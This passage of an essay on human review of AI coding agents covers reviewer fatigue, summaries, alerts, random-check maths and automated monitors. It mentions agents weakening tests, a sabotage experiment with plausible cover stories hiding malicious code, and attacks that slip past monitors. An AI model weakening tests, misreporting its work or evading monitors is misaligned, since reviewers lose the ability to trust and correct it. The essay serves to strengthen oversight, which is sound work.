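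Reviewers also comment less on human-written code. In open-source AI research projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The rate fell for changes with and without signs of AI use, so suspicion of AI-written code hasn't led reviewers to comment on it more heavily. Some changes without such signs may still have been written with AI.

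Chen and Stratton, however, found that reviews at companies became longer and drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

Both patterns can be real, since companies can require thorough review and pay people to do it, while open-source reviewers often work in their spare time. But companies also differ from each other. At the firm in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, approvals without comment became more common.

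Reviews can take longer without being more careful. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between an agent's submission and a person's review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while comments fell. The submissions probably spent most of the extra time waiting in a queue. Chen and Stratton's finding is stronger evidence of effort because the reviews they studied took longer even after the reviewer had started. But more effort may not be enough to catch the faults if the changes are harder to understand. To find out, researchers would need to know how many faults the changes contained and what share the reviewers caught.

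Reviewers seem to focus on changes that look risky. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in open-source projects that sometimes merge changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is a questionable way to save time, because a test that an agent has weakened can let through faults in many later changes.

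### Smaller changes and better summaries

Small changes are easier to read, and developers often split tasks for that reason. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% said that large changes or changes to many files were difficult to review. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects were less likely to merge agents' larger changes. That is only weak evidence for making changes smaller, because large changes often involve harder tasks. Splitting a task into ten small changes also means ten approvals, and a fault may lie in how two of the changes fit together.

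A summary can save reading time, but a plausible one can mislead, as some of the cover stories in the sabotage experiment did. A safer summary would link each claim to evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. For the payments fix, the claim "a repeated request creates only one charge" could link to the lines that enforce this and to a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. CI should supply the test result, rather than the agent that wrote the fix.

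Nobody seems to have tested whether linked summaries help reviewers catch more errors, but there is some indirect support for the idea. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspected the exact lines changed were less likely to approve dangerous commands or access to secrets without a close look, though careful people may simply do both. Long and colleagues also recommend a short path from an agent's status to the code behind it.

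### Fewer and better alerts

Permission requests work badly when those for harmless and dangerous actions look the same and arrive together. Ranking requests by risk would let an engineer skip the routine ones and spend more time on the rest. Users seem more willing to object to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans probably need correcting more often than commands do.

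At Vercel, reviewers raised more security concerns on high-risk changes once a model sorted pull requests by risk. However, more than half of the warned developers in the sabotage experiment still accepted the malicious code. For the most dangerous actions, it would be safer to block the agent until an authorised person gives a specific reason for allowing the action, because someone whose attention has run out may dismiss a warning with one click.

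### How often does a random check catch a rare fault?

Suppose a team merges 1,000 agent-written changes a month without a person reading them, and one in 200 contains a serious fault. That makes five faulty changes a month, or 60 a year. An engineer reads a random 5% of the changes closely and spots 60% of the faults in what she reads. For any one faulty change:

chance of catching it = 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%

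She has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of catching at least one of the month's five faults. The table shows what happens if she reads more.

| Share read | Changes read each month | Chance of catching a fault within a month | Chance of catching a fault within a year | Average number caught in a year, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 14% | 84% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 27% | 98% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 250 | 56% | More than 99.9% | 9 |

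At 30 minutes per change, reading 5% of the changes takes 25 hours a month. Reading 25% takes 125 hours, most of one engineer's working time, and still leaves 51 of the 60 faults undetected.

Random checks are therefore much better at revealing that a team has a problem than at keeping faults out. To catch more faults with the same effort, the engineer could read the riskiest changes instead. If the riskiest 5% of changes contained half the faults, she would catch 18 a year. The team should still read some changes at random, because otherwise it would never learn about faults in those it wrongly considers safe.

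The 60% in this example is a guess, and most teams don't know their own figure. They could estimate it by planting known faults in changes that can't reach users and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security services similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Planting faults regularly might also keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. This remedy follows from the older research on vigilance, but it needs testing in code review.

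Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals a second time, and showing reviewers how their approval rates relate to later defects. These measures take little effort, but the study didn't test them either.

### Fewer agents at a time

The 1993 experiment provides the clearest reason to limit parallel work, because people caught nearly all the automation's failures when monitoring was their only job. But it doesn't establish a maximum number of coding agents. Five agents working on documentation may need less attention than one working on a payments database.

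A team could instead limit how many finished changes may wait for one engineer. If the limit is three, her agents can't start new work while three changes are waiting. This ties the number of agents to the amount she can review. When she reviews a change to the payments code, she could also pause messages from the other agents. Some agents may then sit idle for half an hour, which reduces output, but a fault that charges thousands of customers twice would do far more harm.

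### Using another model as the monitor

The strongest measured improvement comes from having a model check agents' actions. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

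The evidence from real use is less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands, and frequent false alarms would bring back some of the interruptions it was meant to remove.

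The check still misses some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Such a check covers only the agent's actions. An agent can write code that charges customers twice without running a forbidden command, so engineers still need tests and code review to catch such bugs.

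Review agents can help with that, but people still seem to carry much of the load. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. The tools may not be the cause, since overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI.

Automated monitors have limits even at the leading AI companies. In October 2026, the research group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

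Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest giving that job to someone who hasn't just spent an hour approving routine requests.
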